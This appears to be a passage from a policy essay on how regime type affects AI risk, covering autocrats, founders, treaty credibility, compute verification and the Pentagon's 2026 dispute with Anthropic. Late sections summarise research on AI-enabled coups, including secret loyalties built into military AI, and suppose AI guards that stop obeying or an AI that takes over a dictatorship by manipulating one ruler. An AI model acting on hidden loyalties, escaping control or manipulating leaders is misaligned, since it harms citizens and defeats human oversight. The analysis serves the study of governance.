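Some autocrats may have better reasons to be cautious than elected leaders. A ruler who expects to stay in power for twenty years will probably have to live with the results of his decisions. If AI carries a 2% risk of catastrophe each year, he faces about a 33% chance of one while he is in office, roughly four times the chance within a four-year presidential term. He can also accept slower growth now without worrying about the next election.

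Mancur Olson made a similar argument about taxation in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), where he compared rulers to bandits. A bandit who is passing through takes everything, but one who settles down leaves people enough to keep producing so that he can rob them again. A secure ruler would likewise not want to destroy the country he lives off.

An autocrat may fear loss of control more than an elected leader does. Elected leaders expect to hand over power eventually, and most retire comfortably. An autocrat who has spent his life removing rivals would have good reason to stop an AI system that could act against his orders.

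This argument holds only if the ruler is secure. Many personalist rulers fear an imminent coup, so their horizons are short whatever their formal term. They may fear their generals or a foreign army more than they fear AI, and want AI as protection against both. Age also shortens the horizon, since a ruler in his late seventies may not expect to see the consequences of his decisions. Jones and Olken found that neither a leader's age nor his years in office predicted how economic growth changed after his death. This is only weak evidence that rulers don't plan for the long term, because years already served don't measure how long a ruler expects to stay in power.

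Even a secure and cautious ruler has to know that a model is dangerous before he can respond. The dictator's dilemma makes him less likely to find out, because the power that keeps him safe also discourages people from bringing him bad news.

### Xi Jinping's concentration of power

China has moved between types of autocracy. Weeks generally classes it as a machine after Mao's death in 1976, when senior leaders began to share power. In 2016 Reiter concluded that a China governed this way would be unlikely to start dangerous disputes. Whether that conclusion still applies depends on whether Xi's colleagues can restrain him.

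In March 2018 China's national legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency by 2,958 votes to two. Xi began a third term as Party leader in October 2022 with a Politburo Standing Committee made up almost entirely of his allies, and he has no obvious successor. In October 2025 the Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, one of the two vice-chairmen of the commission that commands the armed forces.

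On several of Way and Weeks's questions, China now looks more personalist than it did under Xi's predecessors. But unlike Gaddafi's Libya, China still has a ruling party with working institutions and a professional bureaucracy. Outsiders also know little about what Xi's colleagues say in private, so they could misjudge whether those colleagues agree with him or fear him.

Collective leadership in China was not always more careful than one-man rule. In *Overreach* (2022), the political scientist Susan Shirk argues that China had already become more aggressive abroad under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao. Members of Hu's Standing Committee each protected their own part of the bureaucracy and let the others do the same, so nobody restrained any of them. Under Xi, she argues, officials go too far because they compete to prove their loyalty. An AI programme could go too far for either reason. Ministries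 might each expand their own projects under a weak leader, or rush to exceed their targets under a strong one.

Xi's record doesn't show a consistent appetite for risk. China has avoided a major war under him. Its zero-COVID policy was extremely cautious for almost three years, and then the government abandoned it within days. One would expect roughly this pattern when policy depends heavily on one person, since it can stay fixed for too long and then change too fast.

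Because power in China is so concentrated, Xi's own opinion about AI is unusually important. Few people could delay a halt to frontier training if he became convinced it was too dangerous, or argue for a halt if he decided that China had to win the race. His successor could reverse either decision, and nobody knows who that will be.

### A president as the only guardrail

On 14 September 2026, after the head of Anthropic called for slower AI development, President Trump wrote that the only control AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". According to the Associated Press's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he added that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. In a separate post, he warned against killing "the Golden Goose". CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite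 warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports that he also claimed the industry was already regulated.

A personalist ruler could have made the same claim, but the United States is still far from personalist rule. Voters choose the president, the Constitution limits presidents to two terms, and Trump's second term ends in January 2029. A judge ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws, and states have kept passing them.

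On federal AI policy, though, Trump's description is closer to the truth. The Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's models in June without formal review by other departments. In May, Trump refused to sign a stronger AI order, and no other official could sign it in his place. American checks and balances do much more to stop a president from acting than to make him act, and Congress has passed no law that would require him to halt a dangerous model.

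This leaves the country with some of the variance of personalist rule even though it holds free elections. One president might halt a training run on thin evidence, and the next might ignore a strong warning. Elections limit how long a reckless president can stay in office, but four years is a long time in AI development. A law requiring a halt under stated conditions would make the outcome depend less on who is president.

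Losing office has also become more dangerous for leaders. After his first term, Trump faced criminal charges in four cases. Other democracies, including South Korea and France, have jailed former presidents. Holding former leaders to the law is an important part of democracy, but fear of prison gives a president more reason to take risks to keep his party in power.

### Founders with unchecked control

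Some company leaders also decide how much AI risk to take. Mark Zuckerberg owns a small minority of Meta's shares, but they carry extra votes that give him a voting majority. Other shareholders can complain or sell, but they cannot remove him, so he is the only member of what selectorate theory calls his winning coalition.

A board with formal power may not be much of a check either. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the staff, many of whom expected to sell valuable shares soon, threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had the legal right to choose the leader, but he could keep his job with the support of employees and investors, who had a large financial interest in the company's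 growth.

Powerful executives seem to produce more extreme results, as autocrats do. Renée Adams, Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira found in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (2005) that share returns varied more at large American companies whose chief executives had more power over decisions. They counted having founded the company as one sign of that power. Volatile returns differ from dangerous products, but both can follow when nobody corrects one person's judgment.

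Founders have less to fear from losing their jobs than dictators do, since they would remain free and very rich. Governments can also overrule them. But an unusually reckless founder needs to control only one of several laboratories to put everyone at risk, and American law gives officials no clear power to stop a training run. A company could reduce the danger by letting an independent body veto its riskiest projects, provided the founder could not dismiss that body's members.

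## Whether regime type makes AI safety agreements credible

A company or country that slows down alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. Governments could avoid this by agreeing to slow down together, but each would have to believe that the others were keeping their word. Many political scientists think democracies are easier to believe, because voters, legislators and journalists make it harder for their leaders to cheat. Yet the United States has left several major agreements since 2000, and some dictatorships have kept theirs.

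### Why a democracy's promise might be worth more

Audience costs are the political damage a leader suffers at home for breaking a public threat or promise. James Fearon used the idea in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) to explain how governments convince rivals that they are serious. Any leader can threaten war in private, so a private threat proves little. But a leader who backs down from a public threat looks weak or dishonest at home. If that would hurt the leader more than fighting, the leader will carry out the threat, and a rival who understands this should give way. Fearon suggested that democratic leaders face higher audience costs, which would make their threats more believable.

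Michael Tomz found some support for the premise in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). In his survey experiment, Americans read about a president who either stayed out of a foreign conflict or threatened to intervene and then did nothing. Disapproval was 16 percentage points higher for the president who made the empty threat.

Legislatures may also make promises more reliable. Lisa Martin argued in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that legislators who have approved an agreement are more likely to pass the laws and budgets it needs. An American treaty requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, so it normally has supporters in both parties. Foreign governments can follow the debate in the newspapers and judge how much opposition the treaty faces. American diplomats have much less evidence about whether China's Politburo is united behind an AI agreement.

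### How often leaders actually pay

*Autocratic Audience Costs* (Jessica Weeks, 2008) questions whether democracies make more credible threats than autocracies. It argues that an autocrat can also face audience costs if other elites are able and willing to punish him for backing down, and if foreigners can see this. Weeks tested the argument by measuring how often countries resisted when another state threatened or used force against them. Democracies had no significant advantage over most kinds of autocracy, but countries resisted personalist rulers more often.

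By that reasoning, a Chinese promise on AI would probably have been more credible when senior leaders shared power than it is under Xi Jinping. Even if Xi's colleagues could still punish him for breaking a promise, foreigners would have trouble seeing that they could.

Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard doubted that audience costs matter much anywhere. For *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), they searched international crises since 1945 for leaders who had been punished at home for failing to carry out a threat, and found hardly any. Leaders usually avoid unambiguous threats, and voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches an earlier speech. In 2012, for example, President Obama warned Syria that using chemical weapons would cross a "red line", but when Syria used them a year later, most Americans opposed military strikes.

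An AI agreement could have the same problem. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, a 2026 overview by josefely, cites a poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. A president who broke an agreement to slow it down might therefore annoy many voters. But the president could say that China had cheated first, and voters could not easily check. In China, nationalists might be angrier with a leader who accepted American limits than with one who evaded them.

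### Agreements that did not survive an election

Elections can also put an agreement in the hands of a president who opposed it from the start.

| Agreement | US approval | US withdrawal | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Senate, 1972 | Bush, 2002 | It prevented new missile defences |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Senate, 1988 | Trump, 2019 | Russian violations |
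| Open Skies Treaty | Senate, 1993 | Trump, 2020 | Russian violations |
| Iran nuclear deal | Obama, 2015 | Trump, 2018 | The limits were too weak and temporary |
| Paris climate agreement | Obama, 2016 | Trump, 2020 and 2026 | Cost to the American economy |

Some of these withdrawals are poor evidence of unreliability. America's NATO allies agreed that Russia had broken the INF Treaty, and nobody should expect a country to keep an agreement alone. The withdrawal from the Iran deal is stronger evidence, because an autocracy kept that agreement longer than a democracy did. When President Trump withdrew, international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits, and Iran went on observing them for about another year.

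Senate approval did not protect the ABM Treaty, which had passed by 88 votes to 2. The Constitution does not say who may end a treaty, and courts have declined to stop presidents from doing it alone. A president can therefore withdraw the United States from a treaty that needed the Senate's approval to join. A president could also make an AI agreement without Senate approval, as Obama did with the Iran deal, and a successor could cancel it just as easily.

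The United States may be unusual in this. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009), Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel studied military alliances between 1919 and 1989. They found that autocracies became more likely to break their alliances when a new leader with different supporters took over, but found no such effect in democracies. Alliances are different from arms limits, but the result is a reason not to judge all democracies by five American decisions.

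Leaving an agreement openly is also less dangerous than cheating in secret. The ABM and INF treaties both required six months' notice, which gave the other side time to prepare. If the United States withdrew from an AI agreement on those terms, China could restart its own training runs before the notice expired. A government that cheated in secret could have months or years to get ahead before the other side responded.

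### When cheating pays

Suppose a government would gain *g* from secretly breaking an agreement and lose *L* if the other parties found out, which it expects to happen with probability *d*. Its expected loss from cheating is *dL*, so it complies when *d* is greater than *g*/*L*. If *g* is 10 and *L* is 40, the chance of detection must be greater than 0.25. Audience costs would add to *L*, and if they raised it to 50, a detection chance just above 0.20 would be enough.

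A free press and whistleblowers raise *d*. Suppose satellites and spies would detect a violation with probability 0.15. In a closed state with no other source of exposure, cheating would be worth the risk. In an open state, journalists and whistleblowers might each have a further independent 0.1 chance of exposing the violation. That would raise *d* to 1 − 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.31, and cheating would no longer be worth the risk. To deter cheating in the closed state too, the agreement would need inspectors with at least a 0.12 chance of catching the violation themselves.

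Openness matters less when cheating is very profitable. If secretly building a more powerful AI system were worth 30 instead of 10, *d* would have to exceed 0.75. Inspectors would then need to catch about 71% of violations in the closed state and 64% in the open one, so both would need strict inspection.

The value of *L* depends partly on what leaders believe. If one side breaks an AI agreement, the other will probably start racing again, which brings back the risk of catastrophe. *L* is high for a government that fears this. A government that considers the risk a hoax might put *L* at only 12, and with *g* at 10 it would comply only if *d* exceeded 0.83. A democracy whose leaders dismiss the risk could therefore be harder to hold to an agreement than an autocracy whose leaders fear it.

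Outsiders also have to detect a secret project before it is finished. If they had a 0.1 chance of discovering it each year, they would have about a 0.27 chance of discovering it within three years, which is enough to deter cheating in the original example. But they would have only a 0.1 chance of discovering a project that took one year, and secret AI projects may be that quick.

Governments often refuse the inspections that would make an agreement credible. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that it weakens the inspected country. Sometimes no arrangement does both. An inspector who could confirm that a laboratory was keeping to an agreement might also learn how its best model works. Closed states have another reason to refuse, because inspectors might discover things the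 government hides from its own people.

### Germ weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and was one of the three governments that kept the official copies. At about the same time, Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that employed tens of thousands of people. Biopreparat and military laboratories developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox.

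In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. A Russian émigré magazine in West Germany soon published reports of an accident, and in March 1980 the US government asked Moscow for an explanation. Soviet officials kept blaming meat for years, and some American scientists found this plausible. Two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples and notes that pointed to inhaled anthrax, but they could not publish them under Soviet rule.

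In May 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who was Russia's president and had been the region's Party leader in 1979, admitted that the military was responsible. Matthew Meselson and colleagues confirmed this in *Science* in 1994 by mapping where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

Foreign governments knew even less about Biopreparat. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris and described the programme to British intelligence.

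The United States has also done secret work that some experts thought came close to breaking the Convention. In the late 1990s the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, without a live pathogen, to learn how well it worked. American officials said the work was legal because its purpose was defensive. *The New York Times* revealed the project in September 2001.

| Secret activity | Began | How outsiders learned the truth | Time taken |
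|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | About 1974 | A senior scientist defected | About 15 years |
| Sverdlovsk leak | 1979 | The Russian president admitted it | 13 years |
| CIA bomb project | 1997 | Journalists reported it | About 4 years |

Three cases are too few to establish how quickly secrets come out under each kind of regime, and the American project was far smaller than Biopreparat, so fewer people could have revealed it. Still, the difference is what one would expect if a free press raises *d*. Biopreparat also shows that a state may lose little when others discover its secret programme. Britain and the United States raised Pasechnik's information privately with Mikhail Gorbachev in 1990 and kept it from the public, partly because they did not want to weaken him. His government faced no sanctions for the programme, so even certain detection might not have deterred it.

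Inspections might have helped the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States, a democracy, blocked them. In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected a draft agreement that would have added them. American officials argued that inspectors would miss cheating and could expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. AI companies could object to inspections on similar grounds.

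### Missiles that inspectors could count

The Soviet Union behaved differently under the INF Treaty, which Gorbachev and President Reagan signed in December 1987. The treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of them, more than twice as many as the United States did. Inspectors watched the destruction, made visits at short notice and lived outside one missile factory in each country for thirteen years.

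For several years, the Soviet government let Americans watch it destroy missiles while it hid its work on smallpox and plague. Regime type alone cannot explain that difference. Verification is a likely reason, and missiles are easier to count than germs, which a scientist can grow in an ordinary-looking laboratory. But Gorbachev also wanted the missile cuts, and his country was becoming more open.

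Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001. According to the United States, Russia was testing a banned missile by 2008, although Washington did not accuse it publicly until 2014. Russia had become more authoritarian in the meantime, so the end of inspections may not have been the only cause of the alleged violation.

AI has something in common with both cases. A large data centre is easy to see from space, like a missile base. But a company can copy a finished model in minutes, and the same chips can train a medical model or a hacking model.

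### The proposal to pace the frontier

In June 2026, Anthropic argued that a credible slowdown would require leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to be able to verify that the others had stopped (Quartz, 2026). By mid-September, nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter asking for the tools to "pace" AI development. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said on 8 September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

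Four days later Anthropic's chief executive published a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the attack on Hugging Face suggested a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. Under his plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe.

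Amodei proposed three steps, which countries need not take strictly in order. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the kind of access employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law might otherwise forbid competitors from cooperating. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

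Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call the same day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted all four of the biggest laboratories in favour within nine hours. But Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, point out that the companies had no common standard for a slower pace. They could limit what models can do, how much computing power goes into new ones, or something else, and each limit would need a different method of checking.

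Trump dismissed the idea on 13 September, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". China's foreign ministry replied the next day that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026).

Beijing had an obvious reason to object, because Amodei also wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", as The News International noted. A country that is behind gives up its chance to catch up if it accepts a common slowdown, so China would have more to gain from cheating than if the two countries were level. Export controls may be worth having anyway, but they make an agreement harder to reach.

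China had not rejected the concern itself. Its minister of state security had published his own warning about AI the day before the foreign ministry replied. Singer thinks Beijing's position may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. The Center for American Progress suggests another motive, that the Communist Party may worry most about an American laboratory releasing something uncontrollable.

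### From Washington to Shenzhen

Shortly before the American and Chinese presidents met in September, Chinese state television published a post that many observers read as Beijing's conditions for talks. It asked both sides to separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and said that any rules had to bind American companies and that outsiders should audit them. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States had already met much of the second condition, because it had restricted its own companies' models more than Chinese ones and Illinois had passed a law requiring audits from 2028. But these measures were mostly unpublished federal procedures and state laws, which do not commit a future president.

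American officials floated a weaker proposal, under which laboratories in both countries would "police themselves" and share information about AI cyberattacks. The companies with the most reason to hide violations would then be responsible for detecting them.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. They are nearly the same, except that the American text calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese text calls it the AI dialogue. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) said the next round would take place in November.

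The incident channel could be useful even without much trust, since a country that has lost control of an AI system may want help from others to contain it. But a hotline fails if the other side doesn't answer, as happened in February 2023, when China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. A government or company could also delay an embarrassing report, as Chinese officials did with COVID-19 and OpenAI allegedly did with most of its incidents.

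Neither government promised to slow down. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

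Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but did not describe any, while China's account said AI should stay "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. In 2024, by contrast, the White House put in writing that Biden and Xi wanted humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

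Without a written text, neither government can prove what the promise was, let alone that the other has broken it. "Take part" might mean approving every strike or only switching the system on. Audience costs are also minimal when the audience has no text to compare a leader's actions with.

That month, Amodei (2026) praised the incident channel in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and reported that outside evaluators had started work at Anthropic. He still called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

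### Checking chips instead of trusting governments

Technical checks on computing could replace some of what journalists and whistleblowers do in an open society. Only a few companies can make the chips that frontier training requires, so governments could keep a register of chips from the factory onwards. They could also compare a data centre's electricity use with its declared work and look for undeclared sites by satellite.

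In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit described a way to check the chips themselves. Each chip would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep records of its training runs. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask for records that explained them. They could test whether the records were genuine by repeating small parts of the training. The developer would not have to publish the model.

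Inspectors could have a good chance of detecting cheating by checking a small random sample of registered chips. If a government secretly used 1% of its registered chips for a banned training run, inspectors who checked 29 random chips would have about a 25% chance of finding at least one of them. With 138 chips the chance would be 75%, and with 300 about 95%. These figures hold only if there are no unregistered chips. A government that planned to cheat would use smuggled or secretly manufactured chips, which no sample of the register would include. Chinese Bitcoin miners fooled outside researchers by hiding their location, and China probably has enough engineers to attempt something more sophisticated.

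*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, therefore recommends several independent methods, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protected channels for whistleblowers. They warn that many of these technologies have not yet been built or thoroughly tested. Singer also calls the science of verification "nascent". An agreement signed soon would have to rely on cruder methods, such as satellites and visits to data centres.

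Checks on computing power also can't show whether a model is safe, and a fixed limit on computing power would weaken over time. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a banned model with an eighth of the computing power after two years. Amodei believes progress has since accelerated.

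The United States might not need China's agreement if Chinese progress depends heavily on American models. *America First*, a post on the MTS Live newsletter, suggests that Chinese laboratories learn so much from the answers of public American models that slowing those models would slow China too. If a halt to American releases cut China's pace by half, a three-month gap would take six months to close. The post describes this as speculation, and Chinese laboratories have invented techniques that American ones now use.

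Some cooperation needs no verification because neither side gains by cheating. The Center for American Progress proposes that the United States and China both publish their research on keeping AI under control. If China kept its research secret, the United States could still benefit from publishing, since Chinese developers might use the results to make their models safer.

A real limit on training would require both countries to open their data centres to inspectors, and the United States has many more of them. Inspecting American sites could be hard even after a treaty passes. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but a law Congress passed the next year lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples abroad for analysis.

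## When the state that governs AI is itself the danger

A country could prevent every other AI catastrophe and still end up with a dictatorship that nobody can remove. Its government may need surveillance, secret tests and emergency orders to halt a reckless laboratory, but a ruler could also use them against rivals and critics. A government that can turn inspectors away on national security grounds can also hide its own AI projects.

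### The vulnerable world argument

The best-known argument for giving states such power comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody could uninvent it.

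Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and he considers it luck that these are hard to produce. An AI model that let almost anyone design a pandemic pathogen could create the same problem.

According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. In the semi-anarchic condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from secretly breaking the law, and no world authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary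 widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to that destructive minority. One in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide. If each of them made one attempt and the police stopped each attempt with probability 0.9999, there would still be about a 55% chance that at least one succeeded. Bostrom therefore describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI systems watch the recordings, and officers intervene when they see something suspicious. At $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world GDP. Because it would have to cover every country, he pairs it with strong global governance. On this argument, one dominant superpower that could impose the system on everyone else would be enough.

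Bostrom's argument doesn't necessarily favour autocracies, even though some of them already watch their citizens closely. It supports only the power to stop acts that almost everyone opposes, and a police force that spends its time on dissidents may be poor at that. Domestic surveillance also does little about dangers that come from states themselves. Bostrom thinks it could even make conflict between states worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people.

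Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question and does not judge whether the measures would be desirable overall. He accepts that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. He also accepts that even an unused system would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". Still, he argues that the risk may be worth taking, and that a system designed carefully in calm times might be safer than one built by a frightened government after an attack. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

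### Dictatorship without an end

Past totalitarian regimes either fell or became milder. Nazi Germany lost a war, and the Soviet Union and China killed far fewer of their own people after Stalin and Mao died. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that such regimes weaken when a less committed successor takes over or when officials see that freer countries are doing better. Under a world government, officials would have no freer countries to look to, and new technology might help rulers live longer or choose more loyal successors. Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He also warned that fear of other catastrophes might persuade people to accept a world government.

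AI could make a dictatorship last much longer by watching everyone and by carrying out a ruler's wishes after his death. A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year has an even chance of ending within about 35 years. If AI cut the annual chance to 0.01%, it would take about 6,900 years to reach an even chance.

A dictatorship that lasts this long counts as a catastrophe even if it begins without mass killing, because people could no longer correct anything their rulers did. If a later ruler started a famine or built an AI system that nobody could control, no election, revolt or foreign rival would stop him. Such a regime could still be better than extinction, since people would be alive and some rulers might be mild. Suppose that universal surveillance would cut the risk of an engineered pandemic from 10% to 4% but add a 3% risk of permanent dictatorship. The surveillance would be worthwhile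 only to someone who thought the dictatorship less than twice as bad as the pandemic.

Nobody knows the probabilities, and people will disagree about how bad each outcome is. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the researchers who study human extinction should not settle such questions for everyone else. They said the field's most influential approach rests on an unrepresentative moral outlook and recommends some dangerous remedies. They wanted a more diverse field and democratic control over its policy recommendations. Public debate would be too slow during an emergency, but citizens and legislators could decide beforehand which powers officials may use and which they may never have.

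### How AI could make a coup easier

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. 190 legislators got into the chamber and voted to end martial law about two and a half hours after the declaration, and Yoon complied before dawn. He failed partly because he needed people to carry out his orders, and many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force.

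*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that even dictators now depend on others. If AI systems replaced soldiers and officials, a leader's winning coalition could shrink to almost nobody. The paper describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that the army later adopts. Senior officials or executives could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons, persuade people and break into computers.

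Such a takeover could look legal for a long time. In an interview with Robert Wiblin (2025), Davidson described how elected leaders could use AI to dismantle checks and balances.

A government that halts private AI development would have reasons to exempt itself. It could argue that it needs powerful models to defend the country and to recognize dangerous ones elsewhere, and its lead would grow once everyone else had stopped. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 similarly banned private ownership of the material for nuclear bombs while the government went on building them. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. In 2026, the National Security Agency reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model while the company was withholding it from the public. That was probably sensible for cyberdefence, but it shows how easily a restriction on everyone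 else can leave intelligence agencies with better AI than their overseers have.

Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and giving several groups access to frontier systems. But *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* points out that wider access to these systems reduces the number of people needed to disrupt a state. A government could limit both this risk and the risk of executive misuse by giving legislators, courts and auditors the same models as the executive without releasing them to the public.

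### Whether autocrats should fear AI

A ruler who controls people through fear has no comparable hold over an AI system, because he cannot threaten it with prison or execution. The legal scholar Scott Veitch argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that legal sanctions neither motivate nor deter autonomous AI, and that authoritarian states are as vulnerable to it as democracies. The historian Yuval Noah Harari suggests in *Nexus* (2024) that a dictatorship might be easier for an AI to take over, since the AI would have to manipulate only one person.

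An autocrat who fears his generals may still accept the risk of losing control of AI. Suppose human guards have a 5% chance of overthrowing him each year. AI guards would cut the risk of a coup to 1% but add a 2% risk that they stopped obeying him. His total risk would fall from 5% to about 3%, so he would probably accept the AI guards. The change could be much worse for his citizens, because a palace coup might do them little harm, while an AI system that escaped control might kill them.

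An autocrat's fear may therefore lead him to fund research on making AI obedient, but not to slow AI development. That research could reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but it would also make a dictatorship more secure, because a perfectly obedient system would fire on a crowd if ordered to.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Automated weapons and domestic surveillance also led to a dispute in the United States. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible.

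On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, even though the second treated it as essential. When the company refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. In early March the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

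Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions within about a month and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The court's order describes how the government's reasons changed. A Pentagon official first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude down in the middle of a military operation. The company then produced evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it had no access to models already installed on military systems. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining reason was a lack of "trust", based largely on the company's public criticism. Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process.

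The federal appeals court in Washington, which reviewed the designation under the other law, was far more deferential. In April it declined to suspend the designation, weighing an ongoing military conflict against the financial harm to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a hearing in May, two judges suggested that AI's unpredictability might be reason enough to treat a supplier as a risk, while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model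 might shut down and cause an operation to fail. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation.

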